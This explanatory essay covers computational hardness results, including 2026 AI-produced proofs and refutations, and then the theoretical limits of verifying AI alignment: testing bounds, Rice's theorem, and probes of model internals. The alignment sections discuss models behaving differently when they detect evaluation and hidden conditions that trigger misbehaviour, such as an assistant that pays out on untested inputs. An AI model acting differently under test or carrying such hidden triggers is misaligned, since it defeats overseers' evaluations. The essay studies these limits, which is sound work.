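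Computer scientists also accept that running in polynomial time is an imperfect test of whether a method is practical. A method that takes n^1000 steps is polynomial but useless, while one that takes 2^(0.000001n) steps is exponential but takes only two steps when n is a million. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Computational Complexity Theory*, such cases rarely arise in practice. The classification is therefore a good guide to most problems but not a guarantee for any particular one.

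### When "intractable" can be treated as "unanswerable"

A single question is never intractable in this sense, and judging its difficulty by the family it belongs to can be misleading. Robson had proved that checkers is hard when generalized to boards of any size, but in 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues at the University of Alberta announced that perfect play on the ordinary 8 × 8 board leads to a draw. Their computers had been working on the problem, with interruptions, since 1989.

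Estimates of how long it will take to answer a single question can be badly wrong too. In 1977 *Scientific American* published a message in a new code that readers could break by factoring a 129-digit number. Ronald Rivest, a co-inventor of the code, estimated that this would take 40 quadrillion years. In 1994 about 600 volunteers with networked computers did it in eight months, mainly because mathematicians had found better methods of factoring. Nobody had proved that factoring is NP-complete, and there is strong evidence that it is not. People thought factoring was hard because attempts to find a fast method had failed, which is weaker evidence than a reduction.

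It is reasonable to treat an intractable family as unanswerable when somebody wants one method that gives exact answers to every instance, however large. If P and NP differ, no program can determine in polynomial time, for every list of conference conditions, whether a timetable exists. A software company that promised one would be promising something impossible, like a method for squaring the circle. But a proof that P and NP differ would still leave open whether a fast program exists for every conference of up to 10,000 talks. Aaronson points out that any finite range of questions has a lookup table with all the answers, though the table may be far too big to fit in the universe. Ruling out a practical program for a particular size requires an estimate of the time and memory needed at that size, which a growth rate alone does not provide.

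Code makers pick their keys at random, so they need a problem that is hard in almost every case, not only in the worst case. Quanta Magazine's *Complexity Theory’s 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge* (2023) describes how often hard problems are hard as one of the basic questions in the field. If a code meets this standard, a spy who intercepts a message cannot read it today, just as the executor cannot read the letter he burned. But the spy still has all the information she needs and can keep the message until somebody finds a better method or builds a better machine, while the letter will stay unreadable. A large enough quantum computer, for example, could factor numbers in polynomial time.

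## What the recognition of hardness rests on

A reduction transfers hardness from one problem family to another, so it has to start from a family that is already hard. The evidence that a family is hard ranges from a complete proof to a long record of failed attempts to solve it. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems refuted several hardness assumptions that rested on such a record and proved others.

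### Three grades of hardness

Computer scientists have proved some families hard without relying on unproven assumptions. In 1965 Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the time hierarchy theorem, which establishes that programs allowed more steps can always answer some families that programs allowed fewer steps cannot. For example, some families can be answered in n³ steps but not in n². The proof uses the same diagonal argument as the proof that no polynomial-time method can determine whether any given program stops within 2ⁿ steps.

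Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein used the theorem in 1981 to prove that chess on n × n boards takes exponential time. They translated every problem a program can solve in exponential time into a position where White can force a win exactly when the answer is yes. A polynomial-time method for chess would therefore solve all those problems in polynomial time, which the theorem rules out. Their proof leaves out the rule that a player can claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. With that rule, games are too short for the translation to work, so even this result holds only for chess without it.

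Nobody has proved unconditionally that satisfiability, independent set and the other NP-complete families are hard. Their hardness depends on P ≠ NP, which was still unproved in early December 2026. The hundreds of results that OpenAI released in October did not include a proof, "surely not for lack of trying", as Aaronson (2026) put it in *Podcast about the Topic*. After further results in late November, he felt for the first time that a proof might not be far off, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026).

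P ≠ NP does not tell us whether a problem that already has a polynomial-time method can be solved faster. On a computer that does a trillion steps a second, a method that takes n² steps would need more than 11 days to process a billion numbers, while one that takes n log n steps would need a fraction of a second. To explain why nobody had found faster methods for many such problems, computer scientists assumed an exact minimum running time for each of a few well-studied ones and used reductions to extend these limits to others. The hardness results in this field, called fine-grained complexity, depend on much more specific hypotheses than P ≠ NP.

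### The 3SUM and shortest-paths hypotheses

3SUM is the problem of deciding whether three of n given numbers add up to 0. The textbook method sorts the numbers and then, for each number a, looks for two others that add up to −a. It starts with the smallest and the largest, and replaces the smaller with the next one up whenever the sum is too low, or the larger with the next one down whenever it is too high. This takes about n steps for each a, so about n² in all. According to the 3SUM hypothesis, no method solves the problem in n^(2−ε) steps for any fixed ε above 0.

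The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two points of a road network. A standard method goes through the n points in turn and checks, for every pair, whether a detour through that point is shorter, which takes n³ checks. The corresponding hypothesis was that no method can solve the problem in n^(3−ε) steps, for any constant ε > 0.

Decades of work had sped up the known algorithms only by factors that grow more slowly than any power of n. In February 2026, Kirkpatrick, Kuszmaul and colleagues (2026), in *Preprocessed 3SUM for Unknown Universes with Subquadratic Space*, called the 3SUM hypothesis central to the field and treated it as a long-standing barrier. In October, one of that paper's co-authors helped refute the hypothesis. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, solved 3SUM in about n^1.9992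 steps and all-pairs shortest paths in about n^2.9995, for whole numbers of reasonable size.

The new method came from an AI model. An Anthropic employee had asked an internal version of Claude to check and improve some cryptographic constructions that relied on the hardness of a related problem. Claude instead found a fast algorithm without further human input. Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and extended the algorithm, and Claude verified the main results in Lean.

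The algorithm solves 3SUM and shortest paths indirectly, through the graph problem of determining whether each line is part of a triangle. Earlier researchers had reduced both problems to this one to show that it is hard, and many people came to regard it as one of the most reliably hard problems in the field. Claude found a fast method for a version in which the points fall into three groups, one much smaller than the others. The method adapts a 1982 algorithm for multiplying matrices by skipping every part of the calculation that contributes only to unneeded entries. Combined with the earlier reductions, it gives fast methods for 3SUM and shortest paths.

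What the refutation did to other problems depends on the direction of the reductions:

- Problems equivalent to 3SUM or shortest paths now have slightly faster methods too. One is tree edit distance, which biologists use to compare the folded shapes of RNA molecules.
- Problems that are only known to be at least as hard have no faster method, but the evidence that they need one of the old running times is gone.

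The question of whether any three of n points in the plane lie on one line shows how the second group lost its support. 3SUM can be translated into this question by turning each number x into the point (x, x³), because three different points of this kind lie on a line exactly when their x values add up to 0. For example, 1, 2 and −3 give (1, 1), (2, 8) and (−3, −27), which lie on a line of slope 7. A method that found such points in n^(2−ε) steps would therefore have refuted the 3SUM hypothesis, and people took this as a reason to think none existed. The translation is still correct, and nobody knows a method substantially faster than n² for the points, but 3SUM no longer gives a reason to expect that none exists.

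Hardly anything changes in practice. For a billion numbers, n^1.9992 is less than 2 percent smaller than n², and it falls to half of n² only when n is about 10^376. These figures assume that each step takes as long as before, but Alman and Vassilevska Williams describe the constants in their running times as enormous. An engineer who needed to solve 3SUM in 2025 was right to use the textbook method, and still is.

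Some signs had suggested that these hypotheses were weaker than others. About n log² n comparisons are enough for 3SUM if one counts only comparisons between sums of a few of the numbers and treats choosing the next comparison as free. Given the right evidence, one can also confirm in about n^1.5 steps that no three numbers add up to 0. Nobody knew of comparable shortcuts for satisfiability, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams gave as a reason why the hypotheses about it might need different techniques, and those hypotheses held for three more weeks.

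### The exponential time hypothesis

Around 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis, a limit on how fast any method can solve satisfiability with three conditions per clause. Each extra variable multiplies the number of steps by some factor, and under this hypothesis no method can bring that factor arbitrarily close to 1. The faster methods that OpenAI and Anthropic released on 26 October 2026 refute the hypothesis, because their factor falls toward 1 as the number of variables grows.

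The algorithms work for clauses of any fixed length, so they also refute the strong exponential time hypothesis. Under that hypothesis, the factor by which the running time grows with each added variable gets arbitrarily close to 2 as clauses get longer. The failure to find shortcuts had therefore been poor evidence for the hypotheses about satisfiability.

Experts had been divided over the exponential time hypothesis. Ryan Williams of MIT told AFP that he had publicly doubted it for years and felt vindicated (*Shock, vindication, regret*, The Standard, 2026). Hundreds of studies nevertheless relied on it. Impagliazzo would have preferred a human to refute it and explain the thinking behind the refutation, and he expected almost no one outside the field to be affected immediately.

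Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, calculated the formula size at which Anthropic's algorithm would overtake the best earlier ones. For counting the solutions of formulas with as many clauses as variables, the original version does so at about 2^33,858 clauses. Majdoddin's improvements lowered this to about 2^420, which is still more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, around 2^266.

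Most of the theory also survives, in a weaker form. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, propose going back to a hypothesis that Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt published in 1990. It rules out any method for satisfiability that takes 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps, where ε is a fixed number above 0, and the new algorithms do not come close to that speed. For independent set in a graph with n points, the exponential time hypothesis had ruled out every running time of the form 2^o(n), where o(n) stands for anything that grows more slowly than n. The 1990 hypothesis rules out only 2^(n^(1−ε)). The reductions are the same, and only the starting assumption differs. The paper also discusses what to fall back on if this hypothesis fails too.

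Some assumptions turned out to be right. In 2002 Subhash Khot proposed the unique games conjecture, which concerns equations of the form x − y = b, where only remainders after division by a large prime matter. He conjectured that even when some choice of values satisfies 99 percent of the equations, finding values that satisfy just 1 percent is NP-hard. If so, the known approximate methods for many optimization problems are the best possible, unless P = NP. OpenAI's October release included a proof, so all the results that depended on the conjecture now depend only on P ≠ NP. Aaronson wrote that many complexity theorists had doubted the conjecture, though Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on it since about 2009, never did.

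### The permanent and the determinant

In November 2026 two AI systems proved outright another hardness claim that had long been assumed. The claim concerns two formulas for a matrix, which here means a square table of numbers. For a matrix with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a larger matrix, both formulas use every possible selection of entries with exactly one from each row and each column, and multiply the entries in each selection. The permanent adds all the products, while the determinant adds some and subtracts the others. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* notes that a 13 × 13 matrix already gives more than six billion products.

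Subtracting a multiple of one row of a matrix from another leaves the determinant unchanged, so one can turn most of the entries of an n × n matrix into zeros and read off the determinant after about n³ operations. This method fails for the permanent because the subtraction can change its value. If all four entries of a 2 × 2 matrix are 1, the determinant is 0 and the permanent is 2. Subtracting the first row from the second gives the rows 1, 1 and 0, 0, which leaves the determinant at 0 but changes the permanent from 2 to 0.

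People want to compute permanents because permanents can be used to count things. For example, if each row of a matrix is a worker, each column is a job, and an entry is 1 when that worker can do that job and 0 otherwise, the permanent is the number of ways to give every worker a different job.

In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut. An arithmetic circuit is a list of additions and multiplications that starts from the entries and some fixed numbers. VP is, roughly, the class of formulas that circuits of polynomial size can compute, and VNP is a larger class that contains the permanent. *Meta-Mathematics of Algebraic Complexity* (2026) explains Valiant's proof that choosing suitable entries can turn a permanent of polynomial size into any formula in VNP. This holds except in number systems where 1 + 1 = 0, because plus and minus are the same there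 and the permanent equals the determinant. So over ordinary numbers, VP ≠ VNP means that the permanent cannot be computed with a polynomial number of additions and multiplications.

Until November 2026, people had proved very little about how hard the permanent is to compute. A circuit needs about n² operations just to use all n² entries of the matrix. In August 2026, Aaronson wrote in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* that the most exciting of a batch of AI results was a proof that the permanent needs at least about n² log log n operations. For a matrix with a million rows, log log n is less than 5. On 23 November, Anthropic released a proof that the number of operations grows faster than every polynomial, and OpenAI released a separate proof about six hours later. Both proofs come with versions that a computer can check.

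Before 2026, Valiant's conjecture and the 3SUM hypothesis had much the same kind of support, namely decades of failed attempts and many connections to other problems. One turned out to be true and the other false, and nobody could have told which from that support alone.

Like the ruler-and-compasses proofs, the theorem covers only the methods it specifies. Its circuits can add and multiply, but an ordinary program can also look at a number's digits and decide what to do next. VP ≠ VNP neither rules out a fast program for permanents of whole numbers nor proves P ≠ NP. According to *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (2026), if VP = VNP for circuits whose only starting constants are 1 and −1, then every problem in NP has a polynomial-size circuit of ordinary logic gates. Proving that some NP problem has no such logic circuits would therefore also separate VP from VNP for circuits limited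 to those constants, but the November proofs cannot be used to show that any NP problem lacks them.

### Proofs that a method cannot work

Complexity theorists have also proved that whole classes of argument cannot settle P versus NP. They call these results barriers, and there are three main ones.

In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay considered programs that can consult an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions of a fixed kind in a single step. They constructed one oracle with which P and NP are equal and another with which they differ. The first is so powerful that finding solutions becomes as easy as checking them. The second hides a string of n bits in some cases and nothing in others. Someone given the string can confirm it with one question, but a program that has to search may need to try nearly all 2ⁿ possibilities. The two oracles establish a barrier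 to proof called relativization. Many arguments, including the diagonal argument behind the time hierarchy theorem, work equally well when every program has the same oracle. Such an argument cannot prove P ≠ NP, because it would also prove it for the first oracle, where it is false. It cannot prove P = NP either, because that is false for the second oracle.

Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich described the natural proofs barrier in the 1990s. To show that a problem has no small circuit of logic gates, researchers usually look for a property that no function with a small circuit has. In the proofs known at the time, a good share of random functions had the property, and a program could check for it fairly quickly given a full table of the function's values. Such a property could also be used to break codes, because cryptographers use functions that have small circuits yet look random, and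 the property would distinguish them from truly random ones. So if sufficiently strong functions of this kind exist, no proof of this type can show that NP problems lack small circuits.

The barrier itself depends on an assumption about hardness. If breaking codes is hard enough, then one natural way of proving that problems are hard must fail. Someone who doubts that codes are that hard to break has less reason to believe in the barrier, so it is not independent evidence that P versus NP will stay open.

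By 1990 researchers had found a way around relativization. They replaced logical formulas with polynomials, writing "x and y" as xy and "not x" as 1 − x, and then evaluated the polynomials at values other than 0 and 1. Adi Shamir used this method to prove a theorem about interactive proofs that fails for some oracles. In 2008 Aaronson and Avi Wigderson showed that the method was still not enough to settle whether P equals NP. They let programs ask an oracle for values of a polynomial that extends its answers, and found that P and NP could still be equal or different depending on the oracle. They called this new barrier algebrization.

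None of the three barriers shows that P versus NP will stay open permanently. Each is a proof that certain methods cannot settle the question, like the proof that ruler and compasses cannot trisect an angle of 60 degrees, and it does not rule out other methods. A barrier even helps people working on the problem, because they can discard an idea as soon as they see that it would work with every oracle.

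Barriers can also seem to rule out more than they do. Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Prove Certain Problems Are Truly Hard* (2022) describes how Nutan Limaye, Srikanth Srinivasan and Sébastien Tavenas proved a lower bound for circuits in which additions and multiplications alternate only a fixed number of times. An obstacle in older work by Wigderson and Noam Nisan had discouraged such attempts for decades. Srinivasan said they got round it in "a very silly way". Their result implies that the permanent has no polynomial-size circuits of this kind, and it was a first step toward the theorem of 2026.

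The original barriers concern programs and logic gates, so they did not directly rule out a proof of VP ≠ VNP. In 2017 two groups proposed an algebraic version of the natural proofs barrier. It assumes that some small arithmetic circuits produce results that look random to other small arithmetic circuits. People have tested this assumption far less than the assumptions behind codes. The November proofs must therefore either avoid the pattern the barrier describes or show that the assumption is false.

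The experts' first comments were about P versus NP rather than this choice. Varun Kanade of Oxford, quoted by РБК-Україна's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків*, thought the results might bring a solution closer but that it would probably take new approaches. The barriers suggest the same, since an argument confined to addition and multiplication doesn't cover programs that read digits. Aaronson was more optimistic. Root.cz attributes this to the fact that several of the November results share one framework, based on the geometry of tensors (many-dimensional tables of numbers), so the AI systems may have found a general tool and not just a trick for one problem.

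### How much a hardness result is worth

Reductions strengthen the evidence from failed attempts because they combine the failures on many problems. A fast way to detect three points on a line would also solve 3SUM quickly, so geometers who failed to find one were unknowingly failing to refute the 3SUM hypothesis too. For NP-complete problems, the combined evidence includes decades of work by engineers, biologists and mathematicians who wanted fast methods for their own reasons. But these people mostly drew on the same ideas, and they can all fail because they lack the same one. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried to adapt other matrix identities before Claude succeeded with an older one.

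The value of a record also depends on how precise the assumption is. The table lists the improvement that would be enough to refute each assumption.

| Assumption | An improvement that would refute it | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 3SUM takes about n² steps | n^1.9999 steps | refuted |
| Shortest paths take about n³ steps | n^2.9999 steps | refuted |
| Exponential time hypothesis | a factor per variable that falls toward 1 | refuted |
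| Satisfiability with clauses of unlimited length takes about 2ⁿ steps | 1.9999ⁿ steps | open |
| Stearns and Hunt's hypothesis | 2^(n^0.9999) steps | open |
| P ≠ NP | any polynomial number of steps | open |

A tiny improvement was enough to refute each of the assumptions that failed. Refuting P ≠ NP would require replacing exponential growth with polynomial growth, a far larger step than any taken in October. It is reasonable, then, to stay confident in P ≠ NP while trusting the exact exponents of fine-grained complexity much less than before. However, six cases are too few to establish a rule, and the fourth assumption has survived so far even though a tiny improvement would refute it too.

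A hardness result without assumptions, such as the one for chess, lets people recognize difficulty in advance, but only because somebody has proved an impossibility theorem about every possible program. Someone looking for a mark of unanswerable questions would hope to recognize them without such a theorem. Where there is no theorem, as for independent set, the judgment that no fast method exists ultimately rests on the fact that nobody has found one.

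A reduction by itself establishes a comparison between two problems, which no later discovery can overturn. If a student found a way to detect three points on a line in n^1.9 steps, she would still have an equally fast method for 3SUM. In September 2026 that would have been a strong reason to expect her to fail, because success would have refuted a famous hypothesis. Since October, success would only lower the exponent for 3SUM from 1.9992 to 1.9.

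## What theorems show about empirical alignment questions, and where they stop

Suppose a shop wants an AI assistant to answer its customers and pay refunds, and the assistant has passed every test. Whether it will also behave as intended in untested conditions is an empirical question about a single system. The several theorems that seem to show that nobody can answer this question are all about mathematical models of AI systems. Each applies to the shop's assistant only if some further premise connects the theorem's model to the assistant.

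### What 10,000 clean tests show

Suppose the testers pick 10,000 customer requests at random, and the assistant handles all of them correctly. If it fails on a fraction p of customer requests, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^10,000. That chance is about 5 percent when p is 0.03 percent, and lower when p is higher. Statisticians therefore call 0.03 percent the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate.

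A rate of 0.03 percent would still mean 300 failures in a million requests. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million clean tests. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the general rule that testers need about ln(20)/ε tests, or just under 3/ε, to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a failure that occurs at rate ε.

The bound covers only requests like the ones in the tests. Suppose one customer in 100,000 writes in Icelandic, so a sample of 10,000 requests has a 90 percent chance of containing no Icelandic. The shop then opens a branch in Reykjavik, and half of its requests arrive in Icelandic. One possible assistant handles the Icelandic requests perfectly, and another pays whatever an Icelandic customer asks for. If the tests contained no Icelandic, both assistants produced the same results, so any estimate based on those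 results is the same for both. Their true failure rates are 0 and 50 percent, so the estimate is wrong by at least 25 percentage points for one of them. Srivastava proves a general version for any condition that is rare in testing and common in use.

Testers who think of varying the language can write some requests in Icelandic, but it is harder to test for a condition that nobody has thought of. Srivastava also considers testers who choose each request based on earlier results. If a random rule determines which requests cause a failure, and each request has probability ε of causing one, then m tests have at most an mε chance of finding a failure, however cleverly the testers choose. If ε is one in a million, 10,000 tests have at most a 1 percent chance.

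Some systems may also behave differently because they are being tested. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites an experiment in which Deckenbach and colleagues trained models on texts describing how safety evaluations work. The models then refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks. The shop can guard against this by copying real requests exactly, but that is difficult for situations that have not happened yet, such as the assistant gaining control of the shop's whole bank account.

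Srivastava's proofs concern systems with a hidden condition that changes their behavior, and the paper notes that ordinary trained models need not contain one. The proofs therefore show that a clean run would look the same with or without such a condition, but they don't show that the shop's assistant has one. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) recommends treating every safety claim as a conjecture that researchers should try hard to refute. That is good advice, but a claim that survives these attempts could still fail under conditions nobody tried.

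### No checker works for every program

Claims that nobody can verify alignment often start from a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953. It covers any property that depends only on what a program does, as long as some programs have the property and others do not. "Never pays a refund of more than $1,000" is such a property. "Has fewer than 100 lines" is not, because it depends on how the program is written, and anyone can count the lines. For the refund property, the proof goes like this:

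1. Suppose there is a checker that takes the text of any program and always correctly reports whether the program ever pays more than $1,000.
2. Take any program P. Write a program Q that responds to every request by running P and ignoring its output. If P stops, Q pays a million dollars.
3. Q pays more than $1,000 if P stops, and pays nothing if P runs forever.
4. The checker's report on Q would therefore reveal whether P stops. No program can determine this for every P, so the checker cannot exist.

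*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies the theorem to AI. In the paper, a judge is a program that takes an input and an output and determines whether the output is acceptable. No algorithm can determine, for an arbitrary AI system, whether the judge would accept all of the system's outputs.

But the shop has one particular assistant, not an arbitrary system, and a single yes-or-no question is never undecidable. The blog post *Taming the Fire of Intelligence* discusses a good comparison: no algorithm can determine for every possible system whether it will behave like a calculator, yet people build reliable calculators.

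The post nevertheless argues that developers would have to show that their system will never run arbitrary programs. This requirement is stronger than necessary. If the shop's bank rejects every payment above $1,000, no customer will get more than $1,000 in a single payment, whatever programs the assistant runs.

Melo and colleagues recommend a safeguard of this kind, which runs the judge on every output and replaces any output it rejects with a harmless one. The guarantee then covers every request, including the Icelandic ones, without testing. But it depends on the judge's accuracy. It is easy to write a program that checks whether a refund is above $1,000, but much harder to write one that determines whether the customer deserved it.

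Melo and colleagues published *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* in 2025. If a system always halts and its inputs have a maximum length, the question is decidable, because one can in principle run the judge on every possible input. This is infeasible in practice, since even a request of 100 characters at 8 bits each allows more than 10^240 possibilities.

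Even if every program always stops, a checker can't always determine whether one is safe when there is no limit on the input. Consider a program that reads a number n, runs another program P for n steps, and pays a million dollars if P has stopped by then. This program always stops, but it is safe for every n only if P runs forever. No checker can sort all programs of this kind into safe and unsafe ones.

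Gumbau Mezquita (2026) raises a different objection in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. A system that rewrites its own code may not remain the finite system that somebody checked. The paper uses a 1950 theorem by Boris Trakhtenbrot, which implies that no algorithm can determine, for every logical statement, whether it holds in all finite structures. No general method can therefore certify a property across all the finite forms a system might take. Gumbau Mezquita also proves that no algorithm can determine, for every system, whether its next change to itself will preserve a safety property.

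These results again concern methods that must work for every system. The shop could check each new version before using it and reject any version it cannot check. It could also keep the bank's payment limit out of the assistant's reach, so the limit would hold however the assistant changed.

### Sound, complete and fast

An alignment checker could be possible and still take too long to be useful. In *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification*, Agarwal (2026) argues that a checker whose certificate has to cover every possible input can have any two of the following properties, but not all three: soundness (it never certifies a misaligned system), completeness (it certifies every aligned system), and tractability (it runs in polynomial time).

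The May 2026 version rests on two theorems. One concerns checkers that are both sound and complete. Rice's theorem rules out such checkers for systems that can run any program. For simpler networks, which pass their input once through a fixed series of layers, such checking is NP-hard, so the claim that they have no fast checker depends on the unproved assumption that P and NP differ.

The other theorem shows that a checker cannot be both sound and complete if it tests only a system's outputs on a finite number of inputs. A safe assistant and an unsafe one can behave identically on every request the checker tries, with the unsafe one misbehaving only on some other request. The checker must then give both the same verdict. Certifying them makes it unsound because one is unsafe, and rejecting them makes it incomplete because the other is safe.

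This argument assumes nothing about P and NP, but it does assume that the checker cannot look inside the system. Developers can read their model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), so the theorem does not apply to them.

Agarwal illustrates the result with a network that has two inputs and 32 neurons. The network's output was supposed to be at least 0.5 whenever both inputs were between 0.5 and 1. A fast method called interval bound propagation calculates lower and upper bounds on each neuron's value, layer by layer. The method is sound, but its bounds are often too wide. For example, if x is between 0.5 and 1, it places x − x between −0.5 and 0.5, although x − x is always 0, because it treats the two x's as unrelated. It certified regions covering up to 49 percent of the square of allowed inputs, but was inconclusive for regions covering 64 percent or more.

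This shows the weakness of one fast method, although Agarwal presents it as confirmation of the theorem. Each of the 32 neurons switches on or off along a straight line in the plane, and 32 lines divide a plane into at most 529 regions. Within each region the output changes at a constant rate, so its lowest value is at a corner. A computer could check all the corners almost instantly and settle the question for this network. With many more inputs and neurons, the number of regions can grow exponentially, and this approach fails.

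Großmann lists similar results. For example, Bergsträßer and colleagues studied a simplified type of transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models. They proved that verifying even simple properties of these networks is EXPSPACE-complete, meaning it takes exponential memory in the worst case. Like the result about chess on large boards, this does not depend on P ≠ NP. Großmann acknowledges that such results concern worst cases and do not make every restricted system hard to verify.

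Some claims in this literature are too strong. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) includes a theorem that for any list of alignment techniques, there is a system that none of them aligns. As worded, this is false if the list includes a technique that replaces every system with one that safely does nothing. The theorem needs at least the condition that techniques preserve the system's abilities.

Several useful guarantees are still possible under Agarwal's result. A shop can have a sound and fast check for a limited range of requests, or a slow and complete one for a small component. It can also accept a statistical bound like the 0.03 percent. Agarwal asks anyone who makes a safety claim to state which property they have given up and which inputs the claim does not cover, which for the shop would include requests in Icelandic, since nobody tested them.

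### Inferring goals and reaching agreement

We might be able to predict the assistant's behavior in new conditions by working out what it is trying to do. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) studies the reverse case, in which an AI system tries to infer people's goals from what they do, but the mathematics is the same.

A reward function R describes an agent's goals by giving a number to each action in each situation. A planner p turns a reward function into a policy π, a rule for what the agent does in every situation. An observer who knows π has to find a planner and reward function with p(R) = π. The first theorem is that every reward function fits every policy, because for any π some planner ignores the rewards and produces π.

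Suppose the assistant pays every refund under $50. It may value paying refunds and choose what it values most. It may value refusing them and choose what it values least. Or it may value nothing and follow a fixed rule. All three explanations predict the same payments.

Scientists usually deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and reward function together. Reversing both adds little more than two minus signs, so a reasonable account of someone's goals is hardly simpler than one with exactly opposite goals. The odd accounts above are also close to the shortest possible. The claim that a realistic account of human goals and biases is longer than these remains a conjecture. One argument for it is that people have failed for thousands of years to find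 a simple theory of human rationality, but that is weak evidence.

The theorem assumes that the observer already knows what the agent does in every situation. A shop that knew this about its assistant would already have the answer to its question, whatever the assistant's goals were. The result matters when people have seen only some of the behavior and use a supposed goal to predict the rest. They then need an assumption beyond what they have observed, such as that people usually choose what they want but make certain known mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people constantly make such assumptions about one another and often agree. For an AI system, knowing how its developers trained it might support a similar assumption.

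Oversight can also fail because people and AI systems need too much communication to reach agreement. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, considers agents who exchange messages until, with probability at least 1 − δ, their estimates of how good a result is differ by at most ε. Two agents with one task need at most about D + 1/(ε²δ²) messages, where D is the number of possible states of the task. If 100 yes-or-no facts describe a state, D is 2^100, or more than 10^30. Nayebi also proves a lower bound, which shows that heavy communication is unavoidable when the number of tasks or agents is itself exponential.

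These results allow the agents to start with different probabilities for the same states. Aaronson had already proved that two agents who start with the same probabilities need only about 1/(δε²) messages, however large D is. The shop also doesn't need to agree with its assistant about everything, and if only ten yes-or-no facts matter for a refund, D is 1,024. How much Nayebi's result limits a real system therefore depends on two empirical questions, how much the system's expectations differ from people's and how many details matter.

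### Von Neumann's proof about hidden variables

The same gap between a theorem and the world caused a long dispute in physics. Quantum mechanics usually predicts only the probabilities of results. Some physicists suspected that further facts about each particle, called hidden variables, determine every result in advance. In a 1932 book, the mathematician John von Neumann derived a contradiction from this idea and four assumptions, and many physicists concluded that hidden variables were impossible.

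One of the assumptions was that the average of a sum of two quantities equals the sum of their averages, even if nobody can measure both at once. In quantum mechanics this is true of ordinary collections of particles. Von Neumann also required it of particles that share the same hidden variables, for which every result is fixed, so the average is just that result.

Electron spin shows why this is a problem. In suitable units, measuring an electron's spin in either of two perpendicular directions gives 1 or −1. Physicists can measure the sum of the two quantities by turning the apparatus to 45 degrees, halfway between those directions, and they get √2 or −√2. But two values that are each 1 or −1 can only add up to 2, 0 or −2, so a particle's fixed results cannot add up as von Neumann required.

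*Homer nodded* (Mermin and Schack, 2018) describes how the philosopher Grete Hermann in 1935 and the physicist John Bell in 1966 independently rejected this assumption. The averages must add up over the whole collection of particles, but the individual results, which come from measurements that nobody can make together, need not. *John Bell and the Nature of the Quantum World* (2014) notes that Bell supported the point with a simple example of his own. David Bohm had already published a hidden-variable theory in 1952. According to *Grete Hermann* (2008), physicists ignored Hermann's refutation almost completely for nearly 30 years.

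Dieks (2018) argues in *Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof* that Hermann and Bell misread the proof. In his view, von Neumann claimed only that a hidden-variable theory would have to depart from the basic structure of quantum mechanics, as Bohm's theory does. Mermin and Schack reply that von Neumann wrongly blamed the contradiction on other assumptions and overlooked the one about averages. Von Neumann did write that quantum mechanics would have to be "objectively false" for another description to be possible. Both sides accept that the proof's four assumptions lead to a contradiction, but they disagree about what von Neumann thought this showed about nature.

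Bell then proved a better theorem, which requires results to add up only for quantities that one can measure together, but he later questioned one of its assumptions too. The proof that nobody can trisect a 60-degree angle with ruler and compasses does not have this weakness, because geometers choose which tools are permitted. A theorem about particles or AI systems needs evidence that its assumptions are true of them. If the shop's engineers are 60 percent sure of an assumption, even a flawless proof supports its conclusion only to that degree.

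### Looking inside the system

The assumption that a checker sees only outputs is false for any developer who has the weights and can record each step of the calculation. The developer can use the weights to calculate bounds for a whole region of inputs, as Agarwal did, including inputs that nobody has tried. These bounds can provide evidence about conditions missing from the tests, much as the lines in starlight revealed the chemistry of stars, which Comte had thought unknowable.

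Srivastava considers a probe, a program that uses a model's internal activity to detect whether a hidden condition is active. Suppose the probe flags 90 percent of the requests that activate the condition and 5 percent of those that don't. If it flags 22 percent of the shop's real requests, the condition is active in about (0.22 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05) = 20 percent of them. The shop could learn this even if the condition was never active in testing.

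For this calculation, though, the shop needs a sample of real requests and must know how often the probe is wrong. Measuring the probe's error rate requires examples in which the condition was active, so a probe is least reliable for conditions that nobody suspects. Srivastava also calculates how many samples would be enough to estimate the overall risk. That figure is unreliable because the formula that corrects the measured losses for the probe's errors is right only in special cases.

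### Limits that might survive any access

Rice's theorem is the simplest reason to think some limits would remain even with complete access to a model. The checker in the theorem already has the program's full text, so no new way of reading a model's internals could produce a method that works for every system. But Rice's theorem, like Turing's, does not identify any particular trained model as impossible to check.

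Gumbau Mezquita argues that having a second AI system do the checking would not help either, because a supervisor able to audit a general system would have to be just as general and would need a supervisor of its own. But even a fairly simple program can check a difficult proof, such as one of the Riemann hypothesis. The shop could likewise require an assistant to supply a proof that each change to its code is safe. The shop would have to reject some safe changes because nobody had found a proof, but it would not need an endless series of supervisors.

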